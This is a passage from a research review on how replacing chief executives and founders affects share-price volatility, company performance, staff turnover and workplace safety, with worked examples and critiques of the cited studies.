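Learning about ability does not easily explain, by itself, why volatility rises more after a dismissal than after a retirement. In the invented example, uncertainty doubles, from 2 to 4, when a board fires a leader after four years, but quadruples when a leader retires after twelve. Clayton and colleagues suggest that a dismissal also makes investors unsure about the company's strategy, because boards often fire a chief executive in order to change it. This could also explain why insiders and outsiders look alike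 after a dismissal, since an insider's record under the old strategy is little help in predicting how well that person will carry out a new one.

Companies change more after dismissals than after voluntary departures. From the year before the change to two years after it, the assets of companies with forced departures shrank by an average of 3% after inflation, while those of companies with voluntary departures grew by 13%. Sales fell by 2% in the first group and rose by 10% in the second. Shrinking does not fully explain the increase in share-price volatility, because when Clayton and colleagues allowed for changes in assets, sales and income, volatility still rose by 20–21% in the first year after a forced departure. How much of this remaining increase reflects investors' uncertainty about the new strategy, and how much reflects a riskier strategy, cannot be determined from share prices.

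### Performance under insiders and outsiders

Results can become more volatile after a dismissal without becoming worse on average. *CEO succession, strategic change, and post-succession performance* (Schepker, Kim and colleagues, 2017) is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, that combined 60 samples covering 13,578 changes of chief executive. Performance fell in the short term after a change, but the change itself had no significant direct effect in the long term. Long-term performance improved under insiders, who made fewer strategic changes. Outsiders made more, which led to lower long-term performance.

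Performance did not differ measurably between forced and other departures, in the short term or the long term. This can be consistent with Clayton and colleagues' results, despite the apparent conflict, because a dismissal can widen the range of outcomes without changing the average. If half of the companies that fired their leader did 10% better afterwards and half did 10% worse, average performance would be unchanged. Investors would still have reason to be nervous about each company until they knew which half it was in.

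An average effect of zero is less reassuring for safety than for profits. An investor with shares in all these companies can offset losses at one with gains at another, but an unusually safe plant does not protect people who live near an unusually dangerous one. If dismissals make some companies much safer and others much more dangerous, a study that reports only the average could miss the harm entirely. The difference between the mean and median in Clayton and colleagues' data is a reason to look for such extremes, although the data cover share prices, not accidents.

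The meta-analysis also combines studies with conflicting results. Connelly and colleagues cite several in which companies improved after dismissing a leader, including Denis and Denis (1995), which found large improvements. Huson and colleagues found that accounting results improved more under successors from outside the company. Some of the conflict may arise because performance tends to recover after very bad results anyway. Schepker and colleagues also found that the effect of a forced departure on performance varied with the board's independence, so an average effect of zero may hide differences between boards.

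The changes a successor makes may matter more than where the successor came from. Bhabra, Chou and Tan measured how much successors differed from their predecessors in personal characteristics. Large differences went with worse performance after a disruptive change of leader, but with better performance when the departure was not forced and the company had been doing well. Successors who differed greatly from their predecessors were also more likely to downsize, sell off businesses and bring in their own directors.

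These choices could improve safety or reduce it. Closing an old refinery removes a hazard, but cutting its staff while it still runs may create one. An insider is more likely to know which maintenance jobs the plant can't safely postpone, but may have helped postpone them. An outsider has no such history to defend but may not recognize the danger of postponing that work. Schepker and colleagues' finding favors insiders for long-term performance, but it may not hold for safety.

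### From share prices to physical danger

A company's stock can become less volatile even as its workplace becomes more dangerous. For example, a chemical company might postpone the inspections that close its main plant for several weeks each year. Production would become steadier and profits more predictable, so the stock's volatility would fall. But if the delay quadrupled the chance of a major explosion, from 0.5% to 2% a year, a researcher who followed the company for three years would still have a 94% chance of seeing no explosion, and would then probably conclude that the company had become less risky.

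A company's stock can also become more volatile as its plant becomes safer. If a new chief executive closes the plant to catch up on inspections, the company will miss its quarterly earnings forecast, and investors will react strongly because they do not yet know the successor. Neither a threatened chief executive's caution nor the volatility after a dismissal is therefore enough alone to show whether physical danger rose or fell.

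Investors could correct for this if they knew about the postponed inspections, but a maintenance backlog is usually much less visible to them than quarterly profits, and they may not learn of it until something breaks.

Cziraki and Xu's results on investment come closest to describing what happens inside the company. They found that threatened chief executives limited risk largely by investing less, with little change in borrowing. The effect on capital spending was small, about 5% of a standard deviation for a one-standard-deviation rise in the risk of departure. Lower capital spending could also make accidents either less or more likely, depending on whether the chief executive cancels an untested production line or the replacement of corroded pipes. Routine maintenance usually counts as an operating cost, so cuts to it would not appear in capital spending. Cziraki and Xu acknowledge that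 executives can also change risk by hiring particular managers or moving resources between units, which is harder for researchers to observe.

Records of the work itself would be better evidence. These include the repair backlogs and safety-system outages that the nuclear advisory group suggested checking, as well as maintenance spending, staffing and overtime in maintenance and safety departments, and the number of leaks, near misses and injuries per hour worked.

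A researcher would need these records for several years before and after each departure, and would have to judge carefully whether the board forced it. Comparison companies should have had similar maintenance records beforehand, as well as similar share prices. The same records from competitors would show whether their caution after a rival's dismissal extends to maintenance or leads them to cut it.

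Clayton and colleagues used share prices and company accounts, and Cziraki and Xu added employment contracts, so neither study includes any of these measures. Zhang and colleagues' study of generalist chief executives includes injury rates but does not examine dismissals separately.

Near-miss counts need particular care because they depend on staff reports. Reports may fall after a dismissal because the plant is safer, or because employees do not yet trust the successor with bad news. Automatic records of when a safety system was switched off would help a researcher tell which explanation is right, since these records do not depend on anyone's willingness to speak up.

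## What happens when a founder is replaced

The research on share prices is mostly about large, established companies, where the chief executive is usually a hired manager and the board can hire another. Replacing a founder may be harder, because the founder created the organization, chose many of its staff and set its purpose. The evidence on founders is better in one respect, because several of the main studies use natural experiments.

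### What founders hold that other chiefs do not

Founders often begin with enough votes to prevent their own dismissal. In *Board Dynamics over Startup Lifecycle*, Ewens and Malenko found that founders typically control the board of a new start-up funded by venture capitalists. After the second round of financing, independent directors hold the tie-breaking vote on the median board, and later the investors take control. Keeping control seems to lower a company's valuation. In *The throne vs. the kingdom*, each additional level of control that founders kept (the chief executive's job or control of the board) was associated with a valuation about 17–22% lower. A founder who is replaced as chief executive may still keep a large stake and vote against the successor's plans.

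Employees may also be loyal to the founder personally. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026) used US Census records and found that staff turnover rose significantly after a founder left or died. The effect was stronger in older and larger start-ups, and among employees who had worked with the founder for longer.

Some of what a founder knows is not written down. Economists call a company's particular norms, routines, business practices and tacit knowledge its "organization capital", and part of it may be known only to the people who were there at the start. For example, the founder of a battery company might limit how fast its cells charge because an early prototype caught fire. If nobody recorded the reason, a successor could remove the limit to please customers.

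Finally, founders have unusual authority over an organization's purpose. In *Survival beyond succession?*, Haveman and Khaire (2004) studied this in 2,593 American magazines founded between 1741 and 1860. They classed religious and social-reform magazines as the most ideological, based on a count of words expressing strong commitment in 120 magazines' prospectuses. After a founding editor left, a magazine's failure rate was about 74% higher, and the increase was greatest among the most ideological magazines. The departure of a founding publisher, who handled finances and printing, had no clear effect. Presumably, a campaigning magazine could find a new publisher more easily than an equally committed editor. But the researchers did not separate editors who resigned from those who died or lost their jobs, and some editors may have left because the magazine was already failing.

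### When investors replace a founder

*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018) examined 11,929 venture-backed start-ups founded between 1995 and 2008, about 15% of which replaced at least one founder. Ewens and Marx counted a replacement whenever a new executive took over a founder's title, so their data mix dismissals with voluntary departures and include founders who were not chief executives. They counted a start-up as successful if it went public or another company bought it for more than 150% of the capital it had raised.

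In the raw data, start-ups that replaced a founder did worse. In one comparison in the *Internet Appendix of "Founder Replacement and Startup Performance"*, their chance of success was about 6 percentage points lower, after adjusting for industry, age and capital raised. But investors may be more likely to replace a founder when a company is struggling, which is the selection effect described earlier.

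Ewens and Marx estimated the effect of replacing a founder by using changes in the law on non-compete agreements, which restrict employees from leaving to join a competitor. The ideal successor, an experienced executive from the same industry, has often signed one. Between 1995 and 2016, 14 US states made these agreements either easier or harder to enforce. Start-ups could recruit successors more easily and replaced more founders where enforcement weakened, and they replaced fewer where it became stricter. Legislatures and courts do not change the law because one start-up is failing, so the resulting differences in success are easier to attribute to replacement.

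This reversed the result. In the comparison from the appendix, the estimated effect of replacing a founder changed from a 6-percentage-point drop in the chance of success to a 42-point rise. The direction of the effect is much better established than its size, which is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 11 to 73 points, and a version that compared start-ups with the same investor gave an implausible 90.

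The method also assumes that the new laws affected success only by changing who ran the start-ups. That may be wrong, because weaker non-compete agreements also make it easier for start-ups and their rivals to hire each other's engineers. Ewens and Marx found no clear link between the new laws and the total number of public offerings and acquisitions in each state, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

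Replacement helped more when the founder left the company than when the founder stayed in another role, as nearly 40% did. This is surprising if unwritten knowledge matters, since a founder who stays can still answer questions. Ewens and Marx speculate in *Harvard Business Review* that a deposed founder who stays may confuse employees or undermine the successor, but they have no direct evidence of this.

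### Replacement in ordinary new businesses

Most new businesses never receive venture capital. Chen and Thompson (2015), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, followed 4,172 Danish start-ups created in 1999 and 2000, almost none of them venture-backed. They looked for founders who had stopped managing the business but still owned it. Start-ups that replaced their founder were much more likely to fail, but the ones that survived grew considerably faster than other start-ups.

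Chen and Thompson attribute this to mismatches between founders and their businesses. A founder discovers how good the business idea is only after starting. If the idea is better than the founder's management, it may be worth paying for a more capable manager. If a capable founder has a mediocre idea, the founder may hire someone cheaper and spend the time on something else. Replacement should therefore be more common among both the best and the worst businesses, which is what they found.

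The faster growth of the surviving businesses is weak evidence that replacement helped. If replacement caused the weakest businesses to close, the remaining ones would grow faster on average even if no successor had improved anything. The higher failure rate is also weak evidence that replacement did harm, because owners may have handed over businesses they expected to fail. But the wide range of outcomes still matters for safety, as it did after dismissals at large companies.

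### When a founder dies

Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023), in *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, used deaths to study departures that nobody chose. They identified roughly 25,000 US start-ups where a member of the original team had died at age 60 or younger during the company's first six years. They matched each one to a start-up founded in the same year, state and industry, with a team of similar size and age. In most cases, they counted the three best-paid people present from the start as founders. They called the other first-year employees "early joiners".

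Start-ups that lost a founder were about 26% more likely to close within a year, while those that lost an early joiner were 2% more likely. Among the start-ups that survived, losing a founder reduced employment by an average of 6.9% over the next five years, and losing an early joiner reduced it by 3.5%. After a founder's death, revenue fell by more than employment, so revenue per worker also fell. Losing an early joiner still had an effect ten years later, whereas companies that lost someone hired in their second year recovered within two or three years. This suggests that companies cannot easily replace what the people present at the beginning provide by hiring others.

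*Founding Teams and Startup Performance* (2021), an earlier version of the study, reported that the death of any member of the original team reduced employment by about 16%, revenue by 35% and revenue per worker by 22%. The researchers later abandoned a mathematical transformation because other economists had shown that results obtained with it can depend on the units of measurement. Their newer estimates are smaller but still show substantial and lasting harm.

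Norwegian data show a similar pattern. In *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), Becker and Hvide studied the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs and found that sales at larger start-ups fell by about 60% on average. That figure may not be reliable, because they used the transformation that Choi and colleagues abandoned. Companies more than eight years old also suffered a major setback, according to Monash University's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*

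Kim and Kim (2024), in *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change*, also used founders' deaths, but they asked whether losing a founder makes a company more willing to change. Their sample covered 33,000 US start-ups between 1990 and 2015, and they counted a move to a new industry or location as a change. Start-ups became less likely to change after losing a founder, especially in a recession. Rice Business' *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded* reports a drop of about 24%, while Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves* reports about 50%, although each quotes one of the paper's two authors. The drop was smaller when the founder had more experience in the industry, perhaps because such founders had resisted moving to a different industry.

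Kim and Kim think that founders make change easier because they can bring together the people and money it requires. One of them told Knowledge at Wharton that in established companies, by contrast, a new leader often brings renewal. But changing industry or location is a crude measure of change, since a company could rewrite all of its safety procedures without counting as having changed.

### Why replacement can help when death does harm

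These results are compatible because the studies examine different founders leaving in different circumstances. A fatal illness can remove any founder, including one the company badly needs, while investors try to replace founders who are holding the company back. The non-compete study is narrower still, since it estimates the effect of replacement mainly at start-ups where the decision depended on whether a good successor was available.

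The average effect of losing a founder depends on which founders leave, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 80 of 100 founders suit their companies and 20 do not. Losing a suitable founder costs a company $3 million in value, and replacing an unsuitable one adds $4 million. If founders die at random, the companies that lose them lose an average of $1.6 million each. If investors replace only unsuitable founders, the average gain is $4 million. If investors are right only half the time, the average gain falls to $0.5 million, and if they are right in fewer than three cases out of seven, replacement does harm on average.

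The outcome also depends on who takes over. A planned replacement usually comes with a successor ready to take the job and a strategy to follow, while a sudden death comes with neither. Conti and Graham found in *Prominent Investor Influence on Startup CEO Replacement and Performance* that replacing the chief executive helped more when prominent investors were involved. The successors in those cases were mostly outsiders who had run a start-up before.

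But the lack of a plan may explain only part of the harm. Becker and Hvide attribute the losses in Norway mainly to the entrepreneur's exceptional qualities, and much less to the disruption of changing leaders. If they are right, careful planning cannot fully make up for losing an exceptional founder. In *Young Firm Manager Turnover and Performance*, Wang (2019) found that young companies performed worse after senior managers left for better opportunities created by a UK policy to support businesses in certain areas. This is further evidence that even a living person, who could still explain the work to a successor, can be hard to replace, although these companies had not chosen to lose their managers.

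### Where an abrupt dismissal fits

An abrupt dismissal shares some features with a planned replacement and others with a death. The table compares typical cases.

| | Planned replacement | Abrupt dismissal | Sudden death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason this founder leaves | The company seems to need different skills | The board has lost confidence, perhaps during a crisis | Chance |
| Successor | Usually ready | Sometimes ready, sometimes a temporary appointment | Usually not ready |
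| Unwritten knowledge | The founder can pass it on over months | The founder could pass it on but may refuse | Whatever the founder had not shared is lost |
| Founder's influence afterwards | Often continues by agreement | May continue against the board's wishes | Ends, though the shares pass to someone else |

A dismissal is more like a planned replacement because it reflects the board's judgment. A board with good reason to think that the founder is harming the company is more likely than chance to remove the right person. It may also have approached a successor in secret, even if the departure surprises the staff. A complete break may help too, given Ewens and Marx's finding about founders who left entirely.

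A hasty dismissal is more like a founder's death because a board that acts within days of a scandal may have no successor and little idea of what only the founder knew. It may even leave the company worse off than a death would, since a living founder can start a competitor and recruit former colleagues, or persuade other shareholders to reverse the decision. The board's preparation beforehand is therefore probably the best evidence for judging a particular dismissal. None of these studies isolates abrupt dismissals, so placing them between the other two cases is an inference.

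### Would the founder's safety commitments survive?

Most of these studies measure whether companies grow, survive or sell for a good price. A few measure other outcomes, such as staff turnover or a move to a new industry, but none measures safety. A start-up that sells for twice the capital it raised counts as a success in Ewens and Marx's data even if it got there by cutting its testing budget. The changes that help a start-up grow may or may not also protect a founder's safety commitments, and there are good arguments on both sides.

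A successor may weaken a founder's safety commitments because investors who replace a founder to prepare a company for sale will probably choose someone who can meet deadlines and raise revenue. Safety work often delays products, and its main benefit, preventing accidents, does not appear in the sales figures. A founder who cares about safety may accept a lower valuation to keep control and then use that control to postpone a launch, but a hired successor who postpones one may soon be fired. The magazines suggest that conviction is also hard to pass on. A successor can inherit a rule that lets engineers stop a launch, but engineers might not use it if they doubt that the new chief executive will support them.

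Replacing a founder could do more harm if the company also changes how it treats its staff. *Organizational Identities Hazard Change* argues that altering a founder's approach to employment destabilizes a young technology company more than replacing the founder with an outsider does. In *Labor Pains*, a study of high-technology start-ups, such changes increased staff turnover, mostly among the most senior employees. Those employees may be the ones who remember why the company adopted a precaution. A successor who keeps every safety document but turns a cautious research group into a sales organization could therefore lose much of the knowledge that made the documents useful.

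Growth under a new leader could improve safety, because a founder's commitment to it may be sincere but badly organized. A founder can notice dangerous shortcuts in a workshop of ten people, but not among 500 people on three sites. An experienced successor may introduce incident reports, training and a safety department with its own budget, which a growing company can more easily afford. Some founders are also the main danger. A founder who controls the board can overrule every engineer who objects, and replacing that founder may be the only way to get those objections acted on. Hyman Rickover, who built the US Navy's reactor program, was famous for his strictness, but founders are not necessarily that disciplined.

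Kim and Kim's results could support either argument. If a company changes less after losing its founder, its safety rules may survive because nobody has the authority to rewrite them. That would help while the dangers stayed the same. But if the company began making a more powerful battery, it might keep using tests designed for the old one.

Replacing a founder seems more likely to harm safety where safety depends on the founder's personal willingness to give up revenue and the successor answers to investors who want a quick sale. It seems more likely to improve safety where customers or regulators already punish unsafe products, because growth then depends partly on safety. An airline buying aircraft parts, for example, may insist on inspection records no matter who runs the supplier.

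Outside organizations might also help preserve a founder's purpose. Haveman and Khaire expected that a magazine with ties to a church or learned society would get help finding a successor who shared the founder's beliefs. They found weak evidence that such ties reduced the damage from losing a founding editor, and only at the more ideological magazines. A regulator or major customer could similarly help preserve safety if it had enough influence over the successor to insist on the founder's precautions.

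## Who leaves after the leader leaves

A leader's safety commitments are more likely to last if the people who understand them stay. But the leader's exit can raise collective turnover for several reasons.

The most general reason staff leave after their leader does is uncertainty. *Initial and Longer-Term Change in Unit-Level Turnover Following Leader Succession* (Li, Hausknecht and Dragoni, 2020) argues that staff who lose a leader no longer know whether their jobs will get better or worse, so they look for clues in how good the old leader was and whether the successor has done similar work. Uncertainty can also lead people to stay, since someone with a bad boss may hope for a better one.

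Some employees stay mainly because they like working for a particular leader, and may have little reason to stay once that leader goes. The departed leader may also offer them work elsewhere. Staff may threaten to leave together, as most employees of the AI company OpenAI did after its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023.

The successor may also fire people. The remaining staff may then worry that they are next, and they have to cover their former colleagues' work while training replacements.

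### Resignations at 287 hospitality sites

Li and colleagues tested these ideas with three years of personnel records from a US food and hospitality company. They studied 287 sites, each with about 112 employees, that lost their general manager between June 2009 and May 2012. They followed each site for up to 12 months before and after the manager left, which gave them 6,357 monthly observations. Their main results cover core staff, who made the products or served customers. On average, 2.61% of core staff quit each month.

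The researchers built on Hale, Ployhart and Shepherd (2016), in *A Two Phase Longitudinal Model Of A Turnover Event*, who divided the effect of a departure on a unit's performance into a sudden disruption and a gradual recovery. In the hospitality study, the quit rate can likewise change in two ways. It can jump in the month after the manager leaves, and it can then rise or fall at a different pace from before. Without the adjustments for local unemployment, time of year and other factors, the model is:

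quit rate = starting rate + old trend × months observed + jump × after + slope × months since the jump

"After" is 0 through the month the manager leaves and 1 from the next month onward. "Months since the jump" is 0 in the first month after the manager leaves, 1 in the second, and so on. The old trend has its own term, so the slope measures only how much the trend changed.

Averaged over all sites, the jump was 0.05 percentage points and the slope was −0.02 points a month, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Losing a manager did not, in general, make staff quit. The effect depended on how good the manager had been. The company rated its managers from 1 to 5, with an average of about 3.5, and the researchers estimated that:

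jump = −0.99 + 0.28 × rating

slope = −0.16 + 0.04 × rating

| Departed manager's rating | Jump in the monthly quit rate (percentage points) | Change in the trend (points per month) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.43 | −0.08 |
| 3 | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| 4 | +0.13 | 0.00 |
| 5 | +0.41 | +0.04 |

Resignations jumped by about a sixth of the average quit rate after top-rated managers left, and continued to rise. They fell after weak managers left.

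The paper's illustration appears to mistakenly show a much larger effect. In it, annual resignations rise from 31.3% to 67.8% of staff at a site that loses a manager rated 4. The researchers got this result by multiplying 0.28 and 0.04 by the rating but leaving out the −0.99 and −0.16 terms. With those terms included, the jump is 0.13 points instead of 1.12, and the trend barely changes.

Before their managers left, sites with better-rated managers had lower quit rates, by about 0.34 points for each rating point. Most of this difference disappeared after the managers left, which is consistent with good managers persuading people to stay. But the ratings partly reflected how well managers led their teams, so some managers may have been rated highly partly because unusually few people happened to quit that year. In those cases, quit rates would probably have risen the next year even if the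 manager had stayed.

The successor's background seemed to matter too. Li and colleagues report that resignations trended upward, though mostly only by comparison, when the successor had not run a site before or came from within the site, and when the site fired many people after the change. The slope of resignations was about +0.01 points a month under insiders and about −0.04 under outsiders, and about −0.01 under inexperienced successors and about −0.04 under experienced ones. Each additional 1% of core staff fired in a month added about 0.01 to the slope.

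The researchers had expected insiders to reassure staff. They suggest that staff may find it hard to accept a former colleague as their boss. Inexperience could also explain the result, because none of the 80 insiders had run a site before, while about half of the 207 successors from elsewhere had.

The findings about insiders and experience are fragile. Both disappeared when the researchers used at most nine months of data on either side of the exit, and again when they tested all the influences on the trend together. The effect of firings remained in the shorter period but changed direction in the combined test. The researchers consider the combined test unreliable because the influences overlap so much. Only the departed manager's rating had a similar effect on the trend in both tests.

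### The old leader's closest colleagues

A site's quit rate does not show which people are leaving. *Leader-member exchange and turnover before and after succession events* (Ballinger, Lehman and Schoorman, 2010) examined turnover among 330 employees at 45 veterinary hospitals. "Leader-member exchange" is the quality of an employee's working relationship with their leader. Before any change of leader, employees with a good relationship were less likely to leave than those with a poor one, but in the nine hospitals that changed leader, they were more likely to leave afterwards.

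Nine hospitals is a small sample, but there is some supporting evidence. In a second study in the same paper, 496 employed adults from different organizations responded to a simulated change of leader. Their relationship with the old leader predicted how they felt and thought about the change, which predicted whether they intended to quit. A Purdue University dissertation on 13 hospitals, *The impact of leadership succession on individuals in work groups*, also found that employees with better relationships with the old leader were more likely to leave. However, Schoorman supervised the dissertation, and it may draw on some of the same hospitals.

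How these departures affect safety depends on the old leader's approach to it, so the effect cannot be judged from the number of resignations alone. If a chief executive built up the safety department, its senior engineers may be among the first to follow. If the board dismissed the chief executive for overruling those engineers, the managers who helped to overrule them may be the most likely to leave, and the plant might be safer without those managers.

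A chief executive's closest colleague is often the chief financial officer (CFO). *Does a CEO turnover lead to a CFO turnover?* (Talukdar, Mollah and colleagues, 2025) examined US listed companies from 2005 to 2019. The chance that the CFO left the following year rose by 3.8 percentage points after a chief executive's forced exit and by 3.6 points after a voluntary one, with no detectable difference between the two. Both increases are large compared with the average CFO departure rate of 3.3% a year.

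The type of CFO exit varied with the type of chief executive exit. The chance that a company forced out its CFO rose by 1.0 percentage points after it forced out its chief executive, but by only 0.4 after the chief executive left voluntarily. The chance that the CFO left voluntarily rose by 1.9 points after a chief executive's forced exit and 3.5 after a voluntary one. The researchers think boards remove both executives to show investors they are dealing with a problem, while a chief executive who leaves for a better job may invite the CFO to come too.

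These figures probably understate how often CFOs leave, since an annual rate of only 3.3% would mean that the average CFO stays for about 30 years. A recruiter whom Talukdar and colleagues quote estimates that in more than half of chief executive changes, the CFO also changes within two years. The study does not measure how often both executives leave in the same year, although boards may dismiss them together. Its "forced" group includes exits where the company's filing did not make clear who made the decision.

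Other senior executives often leave soon after a new chief executive arrives. Talukdar and colleagues cite Fee and Hadlock (2004), who found that these departures rose sharply within six months, and Coyne and Coyne (2007), who found that about one in four senior executives left within a year. Such departures can help the new chief's priorities spread faster, but the company may also lose the senior managers who had pressed for safety under the old one.

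### Delayed resignations and temporary successors

Staff may take months to decide whether to leave. *Collective Turnover Response Over Time to a Unit-Level Shock* (Pieper, Maltarich and colleagues, 2022) studied 239 departures of general managers at a large US retailer between 2012 and 2014. It measured how far resignations exceeded the normal level and found that the increase could begin after a delay.

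The delay may occur partly because employees first discuss what the change means for them. These conversations can lead to turnover contagion, in which some people's plans to leave influence others. In the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Understanding how employee turnover unfolds*, Pieper warns that a delay can give companies "a false sense of security". A board that dismisses a plant's leader in March and sees no resignations by April should not assume that the staff have accepted the decision.

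The hospitality results are also consistent with a delay. When Li and colleagues used only three or six months of data on either side of the exit, they could no longer detect a difference between sites in the exit's effect. But shorter periods contain less data, so the test may have been too weak to find a difference.

After an abrupt dismissal, the board may have to appoint a temporary leader while it looks for a permanent one. Hendricks, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Moving On*, studied such appointments in 324 Latin American units of a direct sales company. Collective turnover rose immediately after a leader left, and the unit's performance declined over time. Under a temporary leader, performance improved briefly before declining.

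The study measured how units in a sales business performed, and safety may not follow the same pattern. A temporary leader at a chemical plant might enforce existing rules well but leave a major repair for the permanent successor to approve. An inspection in the first few weeks could then make the plant look safer than it is. Engineers might also wait to learn who will get the permanent job before deciding whether to leave.

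Departures can damage relationships among those who stay. For *Leader Departure and Relationship Dynamics in Small Business Units*, Tremblay and Saint Fleur (2025) surveyed 845 employees in 40 business units in four waves. Units that lost their leader tended to have higher staff turnover. Higher turnover was associated with larger differences in how well the leader got on with individual employees, which were in turn associated with more personal conflict. In a hazardous workplace, such conflict might make people less willing to admit a mistake or question a colleague's work, although the study did not test this.

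### Forced exits and insiders in schools

None of these studies of local managers reports separate results for dismissals. Research on schools comes closer, because public records often show where a principal went next. *Turnover at the Top* (Henry and Harbatkin, 2019) used such records from 1,934 schools in North Carolina, where about 21% of teachers left their school each year. A change of principal raised this figure by about 1.7 percentage points in the first year and by a total of about 3.2 points over three years. The estimate adjusts for each school's existing trend, so schools that were already losing teachers should not distort it much.

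The study also compared two groups of departing principals. The first group had been promoted or had moved to another school in the same district, and so had probably performed well. The second had moved to a lower position, moved to another district or left the state's public schools. Teacher turnover rose by similar amounts after either group left. But the second group probably includes principals who retired or took better jobs elsewhere, so the comparison reveals little about dismissals. The increase was also similar whether the new principal arrived in the summer or during the school year, which suggests that an unexpected change is not necessarily worse for retention than a planned one.

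Demotions are the closest equivalent to dismissals in this research, because the district has usually decided that someone else should run the school. Bartanen, Grissom and Rogers (2019) examined them separately. According to the Wallace Foundation, a US charity, they found that changing principals generally raised teacher turnover and lowered test scores, and that the harm was greater when the principal left altogether. Schools whose principal was demoted suffered no harm, and some improved. The researchers think districts may use demotions to replace ineffective principals with better ones. This fits the hospitality results, in which fewer people quit after a poorly rated manager left.

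A forced exit may therefore hurt retention less than a good leader's voluntary exit, if the board is right about the leader and the staff agree. But a board could dismiss a chief executive for missing profit targets when the safety department admires that person for refusing to cut maintenance. The department would then lose a leader it considered good, and the hospitality study suggests that resignations would rise.

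The school evidence also contradicts the hospitality study's finding about insiders. *The Impact of Principal Attrition and Replacement on Indicators of School Quality* (Winters, Kisida and Cho, 2021) found that teacher turnover in New York City rose under principals from outside the school but not under insiders. The city's ratings of school environment, based on surveys and attendance, also worsened only under outsiders. Test scores fell in both cases. Pieper likewise suggests that promoting an insider might reduce resignations.

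Different types of insider do not easily explain the conflict, because New York's insiders had also worked alongside the people they now led. Schepker and colleagues found that companies performed better in the long term under insiders, but it remains unclear whether boards that want to retain staff should choose one.

DeMatthews (2021) found that teacher turnover rose sharply in schools that lost their principal, compared with otherwise similar schools. *Teacher Retention Following Principal Turnover*, a report by Washington, DC's education agency (OSSE), found that teacher retention for 2025–26 was 5 percentage points lower in schools that had lost their principal a year earlier. Almost all of the difference came from teachers who moved to other schools. The agency adjusted only for student poverty, so the principal's exit may not have caused the whole difference. Still, people who can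 easily find similar work nearby may be especially likely to leave, and this could include safety engineers whose skills many employers want.

### How losing staff could cause accidents

Replacing experienced workers can make a workplace more dangerous because new workers get hurt more often. *Association between Occupational Injury and Subsequent Employment Termination* (Huizinga, Davis and colleagues, 2019) reviews decades of evidence for this. In early US labor statistics, injury rates were highest in the first three months of a job. Loggers who had been in their jobs for two months or less filed injury compensation claims at more than twice the rate of other loggers. In mining, workers in their first year accounted for 28% of more than 86,000 injuries between 1995 and 2004, although this share is hard to interpret without knowing how many miners were new.

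Injuries can also cause turnover. Huizinga and colleagues followed 3,752 new workers at a US appliance factory for their first 60 days. At any point, workers who had visited the factory's health center with a work injury were about 2.6 times as likely to leave as those who had not. A plant with both high turnover and many injuries may therefore be losing people because it is dangerous. To show that a leader's exit caused the injuries, a researcher would need to establish that resignations rose before injuries did.

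Experienced staff can also protect other people. *The Influence of Staff Retention on Nursing Home Quality* (Castle, Hyer and Harris, 2019) compared 3,550 US nursing homes in 2015. Inspectors issued fewer deficiency citations, which record breaches of care standards, to homes where more nurse aides had stayed for at least one, two or three years. Homes where more aides had stayed for at least three years also had fewer citations in the most serious categories.

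The researchers adjusted for staffing levels, the use of agency workers, and the homes' size and ownership. But they compared homes in a single year, and good management may both keep aides in their jobs and prevent citations. The study therefore cannot show how many citations a home would avoid by retaining more aides.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly small differences in monthly turnover add up. A company has a safety team of 40, and each member is equally likely to leave in any month. The number of original members still there after a year is:

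40 × (1 − monthly turnover rate)¹²

If 2% leave each month, about 31 remain after a year, compared with about 25 if 4% leave. The last row of the table covers a case in which only two members of the team understand a particular hazard and each decides independently whether to leave.

| Invented example | 2% leave each month | 4% leave each month |
|---|---|---|
| Original members left after 6 months | 35 | 31 |
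| Original members left after 1 year | 31 | 25 |
| Original members left after 2 years | 25 | 15 |
| Chance that both people who understand the hazard have gone after 1 year | 5% | 15% |

Doubling the turnover rate roughly triples the chance of losing both people who understand the hazard. Contagion would raise that chance further, since close colleagues may well leave together. The company might not notice the loss from its staffing figures. If it filled every vacancy, the team would still have 40 members after a year, but at the higher rate about 15 of them would be new.

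A doubling is much larger than the typical effect of a leader's exit. Li and colleagues estimated that monthly turnover rose by 0.41 percentage points in the month after a top-rated manager left. If turnover rose by that much from 2% and stayed there for a year, about 30 of the 40 would remain instead of 31. A larger loss is more plausible if the dismissed leader recruits from the team or if its members strongly oppose the dismissal.

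None of these studies follows safety specialists, so it is uncertain how many would leave and what the consequences would be. Specialists may be more committed to their work than restaurant staff and stay to protect it, or they may have better offers elsewhere and leave. Losing them also creates a different danger, because a new logger is more likely to be the one who gets hurt, whereas a new safety engineer may approve a faulty valve that injures someone else years later. That accident would not appear in injury records from the year after a dismissal, but the company could get some warning by listing who can still explain each safety system.

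## Accident and care records under changing leadership

A few studies relate changes in leadership to crashes, injuries or the quality of care. These outcomes reflect safety more directly than share prices or resignations do, but most of the studies compare organizations that may have differed before any leader left.

### Airline accidents

Airlines suit this kind of research because serious accidents rarely go unrecorded. In *Flying safe* (2025), Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker studied accidents at 372 airlines in 70 countries between 1990 and 2016. They left out crimes and collisions with wildlife, which reveal little about how safely an airline operates. For 107 airlines, they also had details of the board and chief executive. They concluded that airlines with more "director succession" had more accidents, and that airlines had fewer when the chief executive had been in the job longer.

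"Director succession" measures how closely the directors' ages clustered around retirement age, not whether directors left. Earlier research suggests that boards with many directors near retirement monitor management less carefully. Airlines with above-median clustering averaged more than twice as many accidents as the others. This may be evidence that weak oversight is dangerous, but it does not show what happens when directors are replaced. The estimated effect is also implausibly large. In the fullest model, increasing clustering by one standard deviation would more than triple the number of accidents.

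The result for chief executives is more relevant. In the model that tested their characteristics, and with other factors held equal:

expected accidents = constant × (years in the job)^−0.337

Doubling a chief executive's time in the job therefore corresponds to about 21% fewer expected accidents. If this relationship were causal, an airline that replaced a chief executive of eight years would have twice as many expected accidents in the successor's first year. But the estimate depends heavily on the statistical model. The table's last column gives the probability of a result at least this strong if tenure made no difference.

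| Model | Change in accidents when tenure doubles | Probability |
|---|---|---|
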